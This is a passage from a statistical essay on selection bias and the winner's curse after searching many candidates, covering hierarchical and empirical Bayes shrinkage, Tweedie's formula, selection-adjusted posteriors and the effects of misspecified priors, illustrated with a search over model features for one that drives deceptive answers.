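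Senn's hierarchical version of Dawid's example makes the uncertainty about the prior part of the model. Dawid had imagined an agricultural trial of several crop varieties. Senn considers a class of chemically similar drugs and supposes that the class has its own average effect φ, which the researcher doesn't know:

φ ~ N(0, 1 − γ²) and μ_i ~ N(φ, γ²),

where μ_i is the true effect of drug i. The number γ² says how much of the variation lies between drugs in the class. At γ² = 1 the class average is known to be zero, which returns the original problem. At γ² = 0 all the drugs in the class have the same effect.

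In Senn's numerical example, the noise variance is 0.5, the winner measures 3 and the other drugs average 1. Under the original model, the winner's posterior mean is 3/1.5 = 2. In the hierarchical model with 99 other drugs, it is 1.01 if γ² = 0, because the drugs then share a common effect, estimated at about 1, and the winner's lead must be noise. It is 2 again at γ² = 0.5 and 2.19 at γ² = 0.75. The estimate can exceed 2 because the other drugs' results are evidence that the class is good, so the winner's estimate shrinks towards 1 rather than 0.

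The number of candidates and their average now both affect the answer, as frequentists would expect. Yet Dawid's principle still holds. Senn observes that, given the measurements, it makes no difference whether the drug in question has the largest one. He is disturbed that γ² has so much influence, and that a single trial of one class of drugs provides little information about it.

Gelman and colleagues recommend models of this kind, known as multilevel models, as a general replacement for corrections. They show how much shrinkage weakens a comparison between two candidates. If the noise variance is σ² and the true effects have variance τ², the usual z-score, which is the difference divided by its standard error, is multiplied by

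1/√(1 + σ²/τ²).

In the running example, the factor is 1/√5, or 0.447. Comparing the winner with a feature that measured zero gives a z-score of 2.56 before shrinkage, past the usual cutoff of 1.96, and 1.14 after. If the true effects varied much more than the noise, the factor would be close to 1 and there would be almost no correction. Bonferroni intervals widen by the same amount in both cases.

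To test this, Gelman and colleagues simulated a set of experiments on exam coaching in eight schools, with true effects that varied less than the noise. They ran 1,000 simulations, each with 28 pairwise comparisons between schools. In the uncorrected classical analysis, 7% of the comparisons were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. In the multilevel model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. The share of simulations with at least one significant comparison fell from 47% in the classical analysis to 5% in the multilevel model, although the model used no information that was unavailable to the classical analysis.

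These percentages imply that shrinkage avoided roughly 700 claims with the wrong sign and gave up about 1,100 with the right one. Whether that is a good trade depends on how harmful each kind of error is. The simulation drew its true effects from a normal distribution, as the model assumes, and compared shrinkage with uncorrected intervals. It supports the claim that shrinkage can do what a correction does, but provides little evidence about which does it better.

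Researchers now routinely cite this argument when they omit corrections. *Generics in science communication* (2026), which compares how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret scientific claims, makes no adjustment on the grounds that its mixed models already pull noisy estimates towards the overall mean. This reasoning applies to only part of such an analysis, because a mixed model shrinks only the effects it treats as draws from a population, in this case those of individual participants and individual scientific conclusions. It does not shrink comparisons between fixed groups, so a researcher who makes many of them still faces the multiple-comparisons problem.

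### Learning how many effects are real

A normal prior suits a model in which every feature has some small effect. A team may instead think that most features have no effect on deception and a few have a large one, in which case it needs the share of features with real effects. The statisticians James Scott and James Berger studied priors where the analyst treats this share as unknown and estimates it from all the tests together.

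Suppose, departing from the running example, that real effects follow N(0, 3²) and all other effects are exactly zero. A measurement of 3.62 is then 115 times as probable for a feature with a real effect as for one without. Multiplying this ratio by the prior odds gives the posterior odds. If half of all features had real effects, the probability that this one does would be 99%. It would be 54% if one in 100 did and 10% if one in 1,000 did.

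The size of the search affects the posterior through the learned share of features that are real. If a team tests 100 features, of which about one seems to be real, and then tests 900 more that do nothing, the learned share falls from about 1% to about 0.1%. The probability that the original feature is real drops from 54% to 10%. The Bonferroni correction would also become stricter, but only because the number of tests increased. If the 900 new features had included many strong ones, the Bayesian probability would have risen.

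Bayesians also have to decide which candidates belong to the family. The 900 idle features count against the promising one only because the team treats all 1,000 as draws from the same population. If the team has good reason to think the first 100 are special, for instance because they respond to text about lying, it should estimate a separate share for them. The team has to make this judgement explicit in the model, but the data may not show which choice is right.

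### Tweedie's formula

Both of these approaches assume a shape for the prior. Bradley Efron's *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias* (2011) examines a way to correct the winner without specifying one. The formula, which Robbins first reported in 1956, uses only m(y), now the density of a single measurement across the whole collection of features. For normal errors with a standard error of 1,

E[θ | y] = y + d/dy log m(y).

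The derivation takes two steps. The density m(y) is the integral of f(y | θ)π(θ) over θ, and the slope of the normal density f(y | θ) in y is (θ − y) f(y | θ). Hence

m′(y) = ∫ (θ − y) f(y | θ) π(θ) dθ = m(y) × (E[θ | y] − y),

and dividing by m(y) gives the formula. The second term is the correction for selection bias. Where the density falls steeply, many more features lie just below y than just above it, so noise has more probably pushed a smaller effect up than a larger one down.

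In the running example the measurements follow N(0, 1.25), so the slope of log m(y) is −y/1.25. At y = 3.62 the slope is −2.90, which again gives an estimate of 3.62 − 2.90 = 0.72. The second derivative of log m(y) is −0.8, so the posterior variance is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

The right correction depends on the population of true effects. García Rasines uses an example from Efron in which 5,000 true effects follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, so all are positive and large ones are fairly common. At high values of y, log m(y) falls by about 1 for each unit of y, so the correction subtracts about 1 from each measurement. A measurement of 3.62 would shrink only to 2.63. A team that assumed a normal prior centred on zero would get this correction badly wrong, but with Tweedie's formula it could estimate the correction from the histogram of measurements.

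To apply it, the analyst sorts the measurements into bins, fits a smooth curve to the logarithm of the counts, and reads off the slope at the winner's value. Geneticists use the method on studies that test very large numbers of DNA variants. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* contrasts it with conditioning on the selection, which corrects one variant's estimate without using data from the others. That difference explains why the credible interval in the running example is so much shorter than the conditional interval of −13.2 to 5.1. However, the winner is at the upper end of the histogram, which has the fewest measurements, so the slope there depends heavily on the analyst's choice of curve.

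Shrinkage has also done well on real experiments. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* used 167 experiments at Meta, each of which was later repeated. Shrinking all the estimates by a common rule cut the average error by 12% compared with face-value estimates, and letting the amount of shrinkage vary between experiments cut it by 21%. The 90% intervals had 92% coverage at face value and 91% with either kind of shrinkage, so selection can't have harmed the intervals much in this collection.

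### Decisions after a search

Teams usually study a feature in order to act on it. Suppose a team can permanently switch off the winning feature, but this makes the model less useful, which the team considers as bad as one extra percentage point of deceptive answers. If the team takes the measured effect at face value, the change brings a net gain of 2.62 points. Under the posterior, it brings a net loss of 0.28 points. If the prior is right, teams in this position would lose that much on average by going ahead.

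Bayesians claim more generally that choosing the action with the smallest posterior expected loss is optimal after any search. Let δ(y) be the action that a policy δ recommends after data y, and let L(θ, δ(y)) be the resulting loss. The policy's average loss is

∫ m(y) [ ∫ L(θ, δ(y)) p(θ | y) dθ ] dy.

The inner integral is the posterior expected loss. Minimizing it separately for each y also minimizes the total. If the team acts only after some data sets, the selection rule changes the weights in the outer integral but not the best action for each data set.

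The same reasoning can change which feature the team should pick. Suppose a second feature measured only 2.5, but on four times as many prompts, so its standard error is 0.5. Its posterior mean is 1.25, above the winner's 0.72, so a team that ranks features by raw measurement would pick the wrong one.

Abraham Wald, who founded statistical decision theory, gave this argument some support from the frequentist side. He showed that, under broad conditions, if no other procedure does at least as well as a given one in every case and better in some, then that procedure is Bayesian for some prior or a limit of such procedures. Lindley (1990), in *The 1988 Wald Memorial Lectures*, argues that Wald left out coherence, the requirement that a person's judgements be consistent, and that adding it leads to the Bayesian view. But Wald's result doesn't determine which prior to use. The rule "always estimate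 zero" meets Wald's condition, since no other rule does better when the true effect is zero, and it corresponds to a prior that puts all its probability on zero.

### Who can vouch for the prior

The optimality and the calibration both depend on a prior that nobody may be able to vouch for. Frequentists regard this as decisive.

Bayesians reply that every guarantee depends on assumptions. The Bonferroni interval in the running example requires a known standard error and a normal curve that is accurate four standard errors from its centre. Conditioning on the selection requires a selection rule that the team can write down. A Bayesian states the main assumption, the prior, explicitly, so a reader who disagrees with it can redo the calculation. For example, if the prior standard deviation of the true effects is 1 instead of 0.5, the winner has a posterior mean of 1.81 and an interval from 0.42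 to 3.20.

This reply is fair, but a stated assumption can still be false, and some assumptions are easier to check than others. The team can check its standard errors by drawing more prompts. It can also use the other candidates to check the typical size of a true effect, since the measurements would have a variance far from 1.25 if the prior were badly off. The other candidates are much less useful for checking what the prior assumes about rare, strong features. A single feature with a true effect of 4 would raise the variance of the true effects by 0.016, less than a third of the standard error of the team's estimate of that variance. The feature would typically measure about 4, not far above the highest measurement in an ordinary search, and its posterior mean would be 0.8.

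## When a Bayesian must also model the selection

Dawid's argument applies to someone who has conditioned on all the data. The team that ran the search can do that, but readers of its report may see only the result it chose to publish. Whether those readers need to correct for the selection depends on whether the team followed each unimpressive result by moving on to a different feature or by testing the same feature again on new prompts. The correct posterior differs between these two cases even if the published number is the same.

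### One reaction in twenty patients

*On statistical inference under selection bias* (Mandel and Rinott, 2007) gives a simple example of the difference. A scientist tests a drug on groups of 20 people and counts the adverse reactions. She consults a statistician only when a trial produces no more than one reaction, and he doesn't know how many other trials she has run. In one version, she uses a different dose in each trial, so each trial has its own probability of a reaction. In the other, she repeats the same dose, so the probability is the same in every trial.

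If the statistician starts with a uniform prior between 0 and 1, his 95% credible intervals for the probability of a reaction are:

| Reactions among 20 people | New dose each time | Same dose each time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.001 to 0.161 | 0.003 to 0.698 |
| 1 | 0.012 to 0.238 | 0.062 to 0.978 |

The intervals for new doses are the ordinary, uncorrected ones. With a repeated dose, the statistician learns almost nothing from one reaction in 20 people, since his interval before seeing any data was 0.025 to 0.975. He would have seen either zero reactions or one whatever the drug did, and one is more likely than zero when reactions are common, so a result that normally suggests a safe drug is here weak evidence of a dangerous one.

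This seems absurd unless the scientist might have discarded a great many trials. If half of all patients react, a trial with at most one reaction turns up about once in 50,000 attempts. The calculation allows for a reaction rate that high because it assumes she will keep running trials until she gets such a result. A statistician who knew that she couldn't have run more than 100 trials could practically rule out that rate.

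### Where the correction comes from

As before, p(y) is the probability that the team reports a measurement y, and φ(θ) is the probability that an attempt leads to a report when the true effect is θ. Suppose the team doesn't report its first k attempts but reports the next one, and the reader doesn't know k.

If every attempt concerns the same feature, each unreported one had probability 1 − φ(θ). The joint density of the effect, the k unreported attempts and the published measurement is then

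π(θ) × (1 − φ(θ))^k × f(y; θ) p(y).

The reader has to add this up over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The middle factor is a geometric series that sums to 1/φ(θ), and p(y) is the same for every θ, so

p(θ | y) ∝ π(θ) f(y; θ) / φ(θ).

If each attempt concerns a new feature, the unreported ones had their own effects, which the reader knows only through the prior. The probability that such an attempt goes unreported is 1 − P(S), where P(S) = ∫ π(t) φ(t) dt. The series now sums to 1/P(S), which doesn't depend on the reported feature's effect, and the result is the ordinary posterior:

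p(θ | y) ∝ π(θ) f(y; θ).

Yekutieli calls θ a "fixed" parameter in the first case and a "random" one in the second. He derives both posteriors from the conditional likelihood that frequentists use, f(y; θ)p(y)/φ(θ), which is correct in both cases. In the random case, larger effects are reported more often, so the reported effects follow π(θ)φ(θ)/P(S) instead of π(θ), and the extra φ(θ) cancels the one in the likelihood. In the fixed case, θ is set before selection begins, so the prior remains π(θ) and the φ(θ) in the likelihood does not cancel.

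The geometric series also explains why Dawid's principle still holds. The factor 1/φ(θ) accounts for results that the reader hasn't seen. An analyst who kept the failed attempts would include the likelihood of each one and would not need φ(θ).

A frequentist doesn't need to know which case applies, because the conditional likelihood is the same in both. But Mandel and Rinott show that the scientist and the statistician may want different intervals. Suppose the true probability exceeds 0.25 at every dose, and the scientist consults the statistician only after seeing zero or one reaction. The standard 95% intervals for those results never reach 0.25, so a statistician who supplied them would be wrong every time. The scientist could still be content, because trials with zero or one reaction make up under 2.5% of those she runs. A Bayesian statistician who knows that each dose is new can agree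 with her.

### One feature on twenty sets of prompts

Suppose a team tests one feature on 20 independent sets of prompts, with a standard error of 1 each time, and publishes only the largest result, 2.5. The reader's prior for the effect is N(0, 1), wider than in the running example.

A reader who takes 2.5 for the only test gets a normal posterior with its peak at 1.25 and a standard deviation of 0.71. A reader who knows about the other tests should instead use the probability density of the largest of 20 measurements, which is

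20 f(y; θ) Φ(y − θ)^19,

where Φ is the cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution. Any one of the 20 measurements could have been the one equal to y, and the other 19 must lie below it. Multiplying by the prior gives

p(θ | y = 2.5) ∝ exp(−(θ − 1.25)²) × Φ(2.5 − θ)^19.

This peaks at 0.60. The probability that the effect is positive falls from 96% to 86%, and the probability that it is at least 1.25 falls from 50% to 5%.

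The correction is smaller for very large results. If the team had published a 5, the peak would have moved only from 2.50 to 2.38. A 5 is so far above what this prior makes plausible that making 20 attempts multiplies its probability by nearly the same factor for every likely value of θ, and a common factor cancels when the posterior is normalized.

The team has all 20 measurements, so it needs no selection term. If their average is ȳ, its posterior for the effect is normal with mean 20ȳ/21 and standard deviation 0.22. The largest of 20 measurements exceeds the true effect by 1.87 on average, so when the largest is 2.5, a typical average is 0.63, which gives a posterior mean of 0.60. But the average could also have been 0.1 or 1.2, with posterior means of 0.10 and 1.14. A reader who sees only the largest result doesn't know the average and has to allow for all of these possibilities.

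The peak also depends on the rule that produced the 2.5. A team might have tested new sets of prompts until one result exceeded 1.96.

| What the reader knows about the 2.5 | Peak of the posterior |
| --- | --- |
| It was the only test | 1.25 |
| It was the first above 1.96, on the third attempt | 0.96 |
| It was the largest of 20 | 0.60 |
| It was the first above 1.96, on the 20th attempt | 0.28 |
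| It was the first above 1.96, after an unknown number of attempts | 0.14 |

The last row uses the fixed-parameter formula. Its peak is the lowest because the formula allows for runs much longer than 20, and a feature with no effect would need 40 attempts on average. Once the team discloses how many attempts it made, the reader can replace φ(θ) with the probability of that many failures.

A Bayesian who doesn't know the number of attempts can treat it as another unknown. Suppose the reader thinks it equally likely that the team ran one test or published the largest of 20 results. A result of 2.5 is about five times as probable if the team published the largest of 20, so the reader should now give that possibility a probability of 83%. The posterior mean for the effect is then 0.64. This is a sensible way to handle missing information, but it depends on a guess about how the team behaves.

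The formula for the largest of 20 also assumes independent errors. If the team had reanalysed the same prompts with 20 different settings, the errors would be correlated, and the formula would correct too much. If all 20 results were identical, the largest would be no more exaggerated than any other.

Repeating a test with a new random seed for the model's answers redraws part of the noise and leaves the effect alone, so this is close to the fixed case. Trying the same intervention at different layers of the network is less clear, because the effect may really differ from layer to layer. Yekutieli's "mixed" parameters describe this situation. His example is a set of batches treated with a single compound, where λ is the compound's overall effect and each batch has an effect θ that varies around it. The posterior is

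p(θ | y) ∝ f(y; θ) ∫ π(λ) π(θ | λ) / P(S | λ) dλ.

If the layers hardly differ, θ is practically equal to λ and this formula reduces to the one for fixed parameters. If the team already knows λ well, the denominator is nearly constant, so the result is close to the ordinary posterior. In Yekutieli's simulation, mixed parameters needed less correction than fixed ones.

### Many features in one model

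The search over 1,000 features resembles the random case because the team measured each feature once and the example draws the features' effects from a common population. The winner's posterior mean of 0.72 therefore needs no correction. Under the fixed formula, with the runner-up's 3.40 as the threshold, the posterior would instead peak at −0.01 and hardly differ from the prior. Once the formula accounts for the team reporting only a value above 3.40, the winner's 3.62 provides almost no further evidence about its effect.

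Yekutieli, however, classifies the effects of distinct drugs as fixed, because each is an unknown constant that would not change if someone repeated the trial. One could say the same of the features in a trained model. He recalculates a small version of Senn's example, in which two drugs have measured effects of 0 and 2, with a noise variance of 4. The better drug's posterior mean is 0.40 by the ordinary calculation and 0.16 if the effects are treated as fixed.

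Another of Yekutieli's examples helps to decide between these views. Students' abilities follow N(0, 1), their exam scores have an error variance of 1, and those with positive scores go to college. A college professor should predict an ability of 0.5 for a student who scored 1. Yekutieli argues that a high school teacher who is told to make predictions only for students who qualify for college should predict about 0.1 for the same score.

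But if every student takes the exam once, the teacher and the professor are making predictions about the same people, and those who scored 1 have an average ability of 0.5. The teacher's figure would be right if students who failed could retake the exam until they passed. It is also right for someone who wants to count all students equally, including those who would almost never pass, but that requires averaging over exams that nobody took. A team that measures each feature once is like a school that gives each student one exam.

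One of Yekutieli's theorems supports this reading, at least for lists of features. If the effects come independently from one known prior and the analyst selects each effect based on its own measurement, ordinary credible intervals stay calibrated among the reported cases, whether the effects are called fixed, random or mixed. In the simulation where his unadjusted intervals covered only 65.4% of the selected effects, these credible intervals covered 95.3%.

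Rasines and Young doubt that anyone can label a parameter fixed or random without specifying the process that generated the parameters and the data. That process may not be well defined. For example, a researcher who spends weeks switching between features, prompts and layers is neither retesting one feature (a fixed parameter) nor drawing new ones from a population (a random parameter). Rasines and Young therefore recommend the adjusted posterior, π(θ)f(y; θ)/φ(θ), to protect against any bias the selection may have caused.

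### The cost of adjusting by default

Harville (2022), in *Bayesian Inference Is Unaffected by Selection*, observes that one can reinterpret the adjustment to the likelihood as an adjustment to the prior. The adjusted posterior is the one an ordinary Bayesian would get from the prior π(θ)/φ(θ). For example, the N(0, 1) prior favours an effect of 0 over an effect of 2 by 7.4 to 1. If a team reports only measurements above 1.96, the probability of a report, φ(θ), is 2.5% for an effect of 0 and 52% for an effect of 2, so dividing the prior by φ(θ) raises the odds to about 150 to 1.

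García Rasines explains the new prior as a form of insurance, since it puts more weight on the effects for which uncorrected estimates do worst. It is a strange description of anyone's beliefs about the feature, because it changes with the team's publication policy. If there were unseen attempts on the same feature, it makes more sense to leave the prior alone and treat 1/φ(θ) as part of the likelihood. Without such attempts, the adjusted posterior gives up evidence to perform better on effects that seldom lead to a report.

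The adjusted posterior also depends heavily on details of the selection rule that a reader may not know. Yekutieli calculates it for a measurement of 3.40 and a flat prior. If the analyst would have reported any measurement above 3.11 or below −3.11, the posterior mean is 1.88 and the 95% interval runs from −0.04 to 4.64. If the analyst would have reported only measurements above 3.11, the mean is −2.87 and the interval runs from −15.41 to 3.91. So the reader needs to know whether the analyst would also have reported a large negative effect.

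Statisticians differ on which prior to use when the reader has no information about the effect. Yekutieli keeps the flat prior and treats the parameter as fixed. García Rasines and Young (2026), in *Local asymptotics of selection models with applications in Bayesian selective inference*, prove that with normal errors this combination overcompensates whenever the rule favours large measurements, so the posterior puts too much probability on small effects, whatever the true effect is. They also show that collecting more data need not remove the error, although it is less severe when the selection includes some randomness. They had already proposed priors that change with the selection rule to reduce this error.

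The adjusted posterior is therefore a cautious choice for a reader who suspects unreported attempts and worries about exaggerated effects. It is a poor default for the 1,000-feature team, because the team knows what it did and would be discarding most of its evidence. A team can also select for reassuringly small effects, and the correction must then go in the opposite direction.

### What readers need to know

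Readers can sometimes infer a selection rule from many published studies. *Identification of and correction for publication bias* (2017) uses the fact that, without selection, a significant result followed by an insignificant replication should be as common as the reverse. A second method compares precise studies with imprecise ones. For laboratory experiments in economics, it estimates that insignificant results were 4% as likely to be published as significant ones, with a 95% range of 0 to 18%. For a collection of studies on deworming, the same method could not put an upper limit on that ratio. A reader with one report about one feature has much less evidence, so information about the selection rule has to come from the team.

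Mandel and Rinott (2009), in *A selection bias conflict and frequentist versus Bayesian viewpoints*, ask whether a drug company that publishes selectively should reveal all its experiments. Full disclosure is the best solution for an outside Bayesian, who then has the same data as the team and doesn't need to model the selection. The disclosure can be short if the tests of a feature have independent normal errors of the same known size, because the number of tests and their average then contain all the information in the data about the effect. For example, "Twenty sets of prompts, average 0.63" would let the reader reproduce the team's posterior exactly.

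A team that can't release this much should at least report how many times it tested the feature, whether those tests shared prompts, how it chose the result to publish, and whether it would have published a weaker one. It must also separate repeated tests of the reported feature from tests of other features. With the N(0, 1) prior and a largest result of 2.5 from 20 tests, the posterior peaks at 1.25 if the tests covered 20 different features and at 0.60 if they all covered the same one.

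## How a wrong prior brings the selection problem back

A team that keeps all 1,000 measurements doesn't need a selection term in its posterior, but it does need the right prior. With a wrong prior, the posterior formula can fail badly for the feature that ranked first, even if it works well for a feature picked at random.

### A prior four times too wide

Suppose the true effects still follow N(0, 0.5²), but the analyst assumes N(0, 2²). The analyst's posterior for a feature that measures y has

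mean = 4/(4 + 1) × y = 0.8y and variance = (4 × 1)/(4 + 1) = 0.8,

so the 95% credible interval is 0.8y ± 1.96√0.8, or 0.8y ± 1.75.

Take a feature picked at random and write its measurement as y = θ + ε, where ε is noise with a variance of 1. The interval contains θ if its centre is within 1.75 of θ. The distance between them is

0.8y − θ = 0.8ε − 0.2θ,

which has variance 0.64 × 1 + 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.65 and standard deviation 0.806. Since 1.75 is 2.17 of these standard deviations, the interval contains the true effect about 97% of the time. Its centre is in the wrong place, but it is also twice as wide as the correct interval, which more than makes up for that.

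For the winner, measured at 3.62, the analyst's interval is 2.90 ± 1.75, or 1.14 to 4.65. The correct posterior, based on the actual population of effects, has a mean of 0.72 and a standard deviation of 0.447. The bottom of the analyst's interval is 0.94 standard deviations above that mean, so the interval has only a 17% probability of containing the true effect. Averaged over many searches, in which the top measurement varies, the probability is about 20%.

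The wrong prior moves the estimate from 0.2y to 0.8y, an error of 0.6y. For a feature picked at random this error averages 0.54 in size and is as often downward as upward. For the winner it is 2.17, and upward. The same calculation for other priors gives:

| Assumed standard deviation of true effects | Interval for the winner | Coverage for a random feature | Probability that the winner's interval is right |
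| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | −0.26 to 0.69 | 68% | 45% |
| 0.5 (correct) | −0.15 to 1.60 | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 0.42 to 3.20 | 99% | 75% |
| 2 | 1.14 to 4.65 | 97% | 17% |
| Unlimited (flat prior) | 1.66 to 5.58 | 95% | 2% |

Assuming too little variation gives poor coverage everywhere, but an analyst who assumes too much gets coverage of at least 95% over the whole list and could easily be reassured by that. More generally, Dawid wrote in a comment under Senn's 2013 essay that sensitivity to the prior "can be enormously inflated" when analysts choose what to estimate after seeing the data.

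### What a flat prior assumes

Analysts often choose a flat or very wide prior to avoid assuming anything about the effect. Rasines and Young use an example of Dawid's to show why this fails under selection. An analyst measures Y ~ N(θ, 1), reports on θ only if Y is positive, and uses the prior N(0, λ²). The posterior mean is λ²/(1 + λ²) × y, so a large λ leaves the measurement almost uncorrected.

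That is right only if θ is large. When θ is 3, the reported measurements exceed it by only 0.004 on average, because nearly every measurement is positive. The average excess is 0.80 when θ is 0 and 1.53 when θ is −1. A prior with λ = 10 puts 84% of its probability on effects larger than 2 in size. In the feature search, that would mean that for about five in every six features, switching the feature off changes the rate of deceptive answers by more than two percentage points. Few researchers believe this, but a team that reports the face-value interval as a posterior assumes something even more extreme.

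Without selection, a wide prior does little harm because the data outweigh it. Selection biases the data by an amount that depends on θ, so a prior on the size of θ is also a prior on the size of the bias.

A moderate prior can fail too. Rasines and Young simulated the earlier example with the prior N(0, 1) and a measurement variance of 0.2, where the analyst reports a 90% interval only for positive measurements. For fixed values of θ, the coverage works out as follows:

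| True effect | Chance of a report | Coverage if the analyst always reports | Coverage among reported cases |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −0.70 | 6% | 91% | 0% |
| −0.50 | 13% | 92% | 57% |
| −0.25 | 29% | 93% | 84% |
| 0 | 50% | 93% | 93% |
| 0.50 | 87% | 92% | 98% |
| 1.00 | 99% | 90% | 91% |

Suppose the true effects all lie near −0.5 and the analyst doesn't know this. An analyst who reports every measurement still gets 92% coverage despite the mistaken prior, but one who reports only positive measurements gets 57%.

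### Priors that cannot learn

A conjugate prior gives a posterior of the same mathematical form, as a normal prior does when the errors are normal. Analysts like conjugate priors because they make the calculation easy. Dawid argued that in problems with many unknowns these priors typically have "an unreasonable determinism property". Senn attributes this to the prior's built-in assumption that the population of effects is fully known.

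In *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, Senn describes a researcher who is planning to study whether a new rheumatism drug affects blood pressure and chooses the prior N(0, 4²), in millimetres of mercury. Individual readings have a variance of about 120, so the average from eight patients has a variance of about 15. The prior's variance is 16, so the data already count for slightly more than the prior. A few days later, a colleague finishes a huge project that establishes the true effects of earlier rheumatism drugs. The researcher cannot use these results because the prior, though vague about the new drug, is "infinitely informative" about the population of drugs, and no discovery about that population can change it.

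In practice the researcher would replace the prior. Senn objects that this isn't Bayesian updating, but accepts that the results may still be good enough to use. Christian Hennig replied under the post that replacing a prior is like a frequentist's test of whether a model fits, and that frequentists understand their version better.

The analyst who assumed N(0, 2²) is in the same position as Senn's researcher. Under that prior, the 1,000 measurements should have a variance of 5, but their actual variance will be about 1.25. Such measurements are roughly 10^138 times as probable if the true effects have a standard deviation of 0.5 as they are if it is 2. An analyst who had given 0.5 even a one-in-a-billion chance would now be almost certain of it. But with the standard deviation fixed at 2, the winner's interval stays at 1.14 to 4.65 regardless of the measurements for the other 999 features.

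### Rare large effects

The correction for an extreme measurement depends mostly on the tails of the prior, where the team has the least data.

Suppose one feature in 1,000 has an effect drawn from N(0, 3²), while the effects of the rest are still drawn from N(0, 0.5²). This raises the variance of the true effects only from 0.25 to 0.259, too little for the team to notice.

For a winner at 3.62, the second population makes little difference, raising the posterior mean from 0.72 to 0.81. A measurement that large is 35 times as probable for a feature from the second population, but such features are so rare that the winner has only a 3% chance of being one. For a winner at 5, that chance is 69% and the correct posterior mean is 3.4. An analyst who assumes a single normal population would estimate 1.0, with an interval of 0.12 to 1.88, and would probably dismiss a feature with a large effect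 on deception.

A measurement of 5 is evidence against the single normal population, which would produce such a measurement in only about one search in 260. With the second population, the rate is about one in 16. But the analyst can use this evidence only if the prior already included some such alternative, and can learn almost nothing from a single winner about how common these features are or how large their effects can be.

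### Base rates set one candidate at a time

Some explanations are better treated as true or false than as having a larger or smaller effect. A likelihood ratio can then summarise the evidence. It is the probability of the data if the explanation is true divided by the probability if it is false. If the ratio is 100, a prior probability of 1 in 10 gives posterior odds of 100/9, or a probability of 92%, while a prior of 1 in 1,000 gives odds of 100/999, or 9%.

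An analyst who considers one feature on its own may think 1 in 10 is a sensible prior that it drives deceptive answers, since it responds to text about lying. The analyst may think the same about the next feature. Applied to all 1,000 features, this prior implies that about 100 of them drive deceptive answers. If the analyst expects only one to do so, the prior must average 1 in 1,000 per feature. Applying Bayes' theorem does not correct a prior that is too high, because the theorem works with any prior. This error is most likely when the analyst thinks about the prior only after seeing which feature was selected.

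The lower figure is right because the search also turns up false leads. The likelihood ratio for a false explanation averages 1, so it can reach 100 at most 1% of the time. A search over 1,000 features can therefore turn up as many as ten false leads this strong, on average. With ten false leads and one real driver, each of the eleven has about a 1 in 11 chance of being the real one, or 9%.

The mistake changes the team's conclusions about the few features that stand out, but makes no practical difference for the rest. A feature with a likelihood ratio of 0.3, for example, has a posterior probability of 3% under the first prior and 0.03% under the second, and the team ignores it either way.

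### A wrong likelihood

Even a correct prior gives a wrong posterior if the likelihood is wrong. The standard error of 1 in the running example assumes 400 independent prompts. Suppose the team instead wrote 40 templates and made ten variations of each, and that for any given feature, the effects on two variations of the same template have a correlation of 1/3. The variance of the average is then 1 + 9 × 1/3 = 4 times as large, so the standard error is 2.

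If the errors remain independent between features, the measurements have a variance of 4.25 and the winner's measurement averages 6.68. For a winner measuring 6.68, an analyst who uses the correct prior N(0, 0.5²) but assumes a standard error of 1 computes a posterior mean of 1.34 and an interval of 0.46 to 2.21. The correct posterior mean is 0.39. The analyst's interval contains the true effect for 88% of features picked at random, but for only about 45% of winners measuring 6.68.

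This error affects frequentist intervals too. The Bonferroni interval for the winner would be 6.68 ± 4.06 when it should be 6.68 ± 8.11, so it would wrongly exclude zero. Under either approach, the team can fix the error by averaging the results within each template and computing the standard error from the 40 averages, or by writing more templates.

### Estimating the prior from the candidates

Bayesians usually reply that nobody should assume N(0, 2²) when there are 1,000 measurements to estimate the prior from. This reply is convincing for errors in the prior's overall spread, since empirical Bayes would bring the winner's interval close to the correct one.

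However, the method depends on knowing how large the noise is. The team with 40 templates would see a variance of 4.25, subtract 1 for noise, and attribute the other 3.25 to true effects. Its estimated prior would shrink the winner only from 6.68 to 5.11, with an interval of 3.39 to 6.82, which almost never contains the true effect. An analyst who had kept the prior N(0, 0.5²) would have done much better, because the team, in learning its prior from the data, mistook noise for evidence of large effects.

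The method also needs many comparable candidates, and even then it helps little in the tails, where it would miss the rare second population.

### Allowing for heavier tails

Analysts can allow for rare large effects by using a heavy-tailed prior, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does. Such a prior shrinks small measurements but leaves very large ones almost unchanged.

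*Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* takes this approach for the experiments that Meta runs on its products. Past experiments supply an overall variance τ for the true effects. The method then adjusts the variance for each experiment according to its own result. With a prior mean of zero, it uses the prior variance

v = (y² + τ)/4

and multiplies the measurement by v/(v + σ²), where σ is the standard error. This approximates a Cauchy prior, which has very heavy tails. The difference between the estimate and the measurement vanishes as y grows, whereas with a fixed normal prior it grows without limit.

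The paper's simulations selected experiments that passed a significance test and compared three kinds of estimate: face value, shrinkage by one common rule, and hybrid shrinkage. The common rule was best when the prior was right. It became less accurate when the true effects had a mean well above the assumed zero or came from a heavy-tailed distribution, and with the heaviest tails it did worse than the face-value estimates. Hybrid shrinkage beat the face-value estimates with both the higher mean and the heavy tails.

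A third set of simulations selected experiments on two measures but analysed only one. A team would do the same if it required a feature to pass both an ablation test and a steering test, then reported a posterior from the ablation alone. If the two effects are correlated, passing the steering test is evidence of a larger ablation effect, so a posterior that ignores the steering result is too low. The common rule shrank estimates too much as the correlation rose. Hybrid shrinkage was less biased, but its intervals were wider than necessary and its squared error was larger than the common rule's.

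In Meta's repeated experiments, hybrid shrinkage had a smaller average error than the common rule, which had pulled the winners too close to the overall mean. This suggests that true effects at Meta have heavy tails. Meta's staff developed the method and tested it on Meta's own data, in experiments with about 940 units each. The second result for each experiment is also noisy, which adds the same kind of error to all three methods and probably hides part of the improvement.

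The running example shows the drawback this protection can have. With τ = 0.25, the winner at 3.62 gets a prior variance of 3.34. The hybrid estimate is 2.79, and its 95% interval, 1.07 to 4.51, has a 22% probability of containing the true effect. This is hardly better than assuming N(0, 2²). The method widens the prior when a measurement is large, but in a search over mostly noise, large measurements need the most correction. The formula never lowers an estimate by more than one standard error, while the winner of this search is on average 2.90 too high.

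In the search with a rare second population, the hybrid estimate for the winner at 5 is 4.3, while the normal prior gives 1.0 and the correct value is 3.4. So heavy tails help if strong features exist and hurt if they don't, and the measurements in a single search are poor evidence of whether they exist.

### Relying less on the prior

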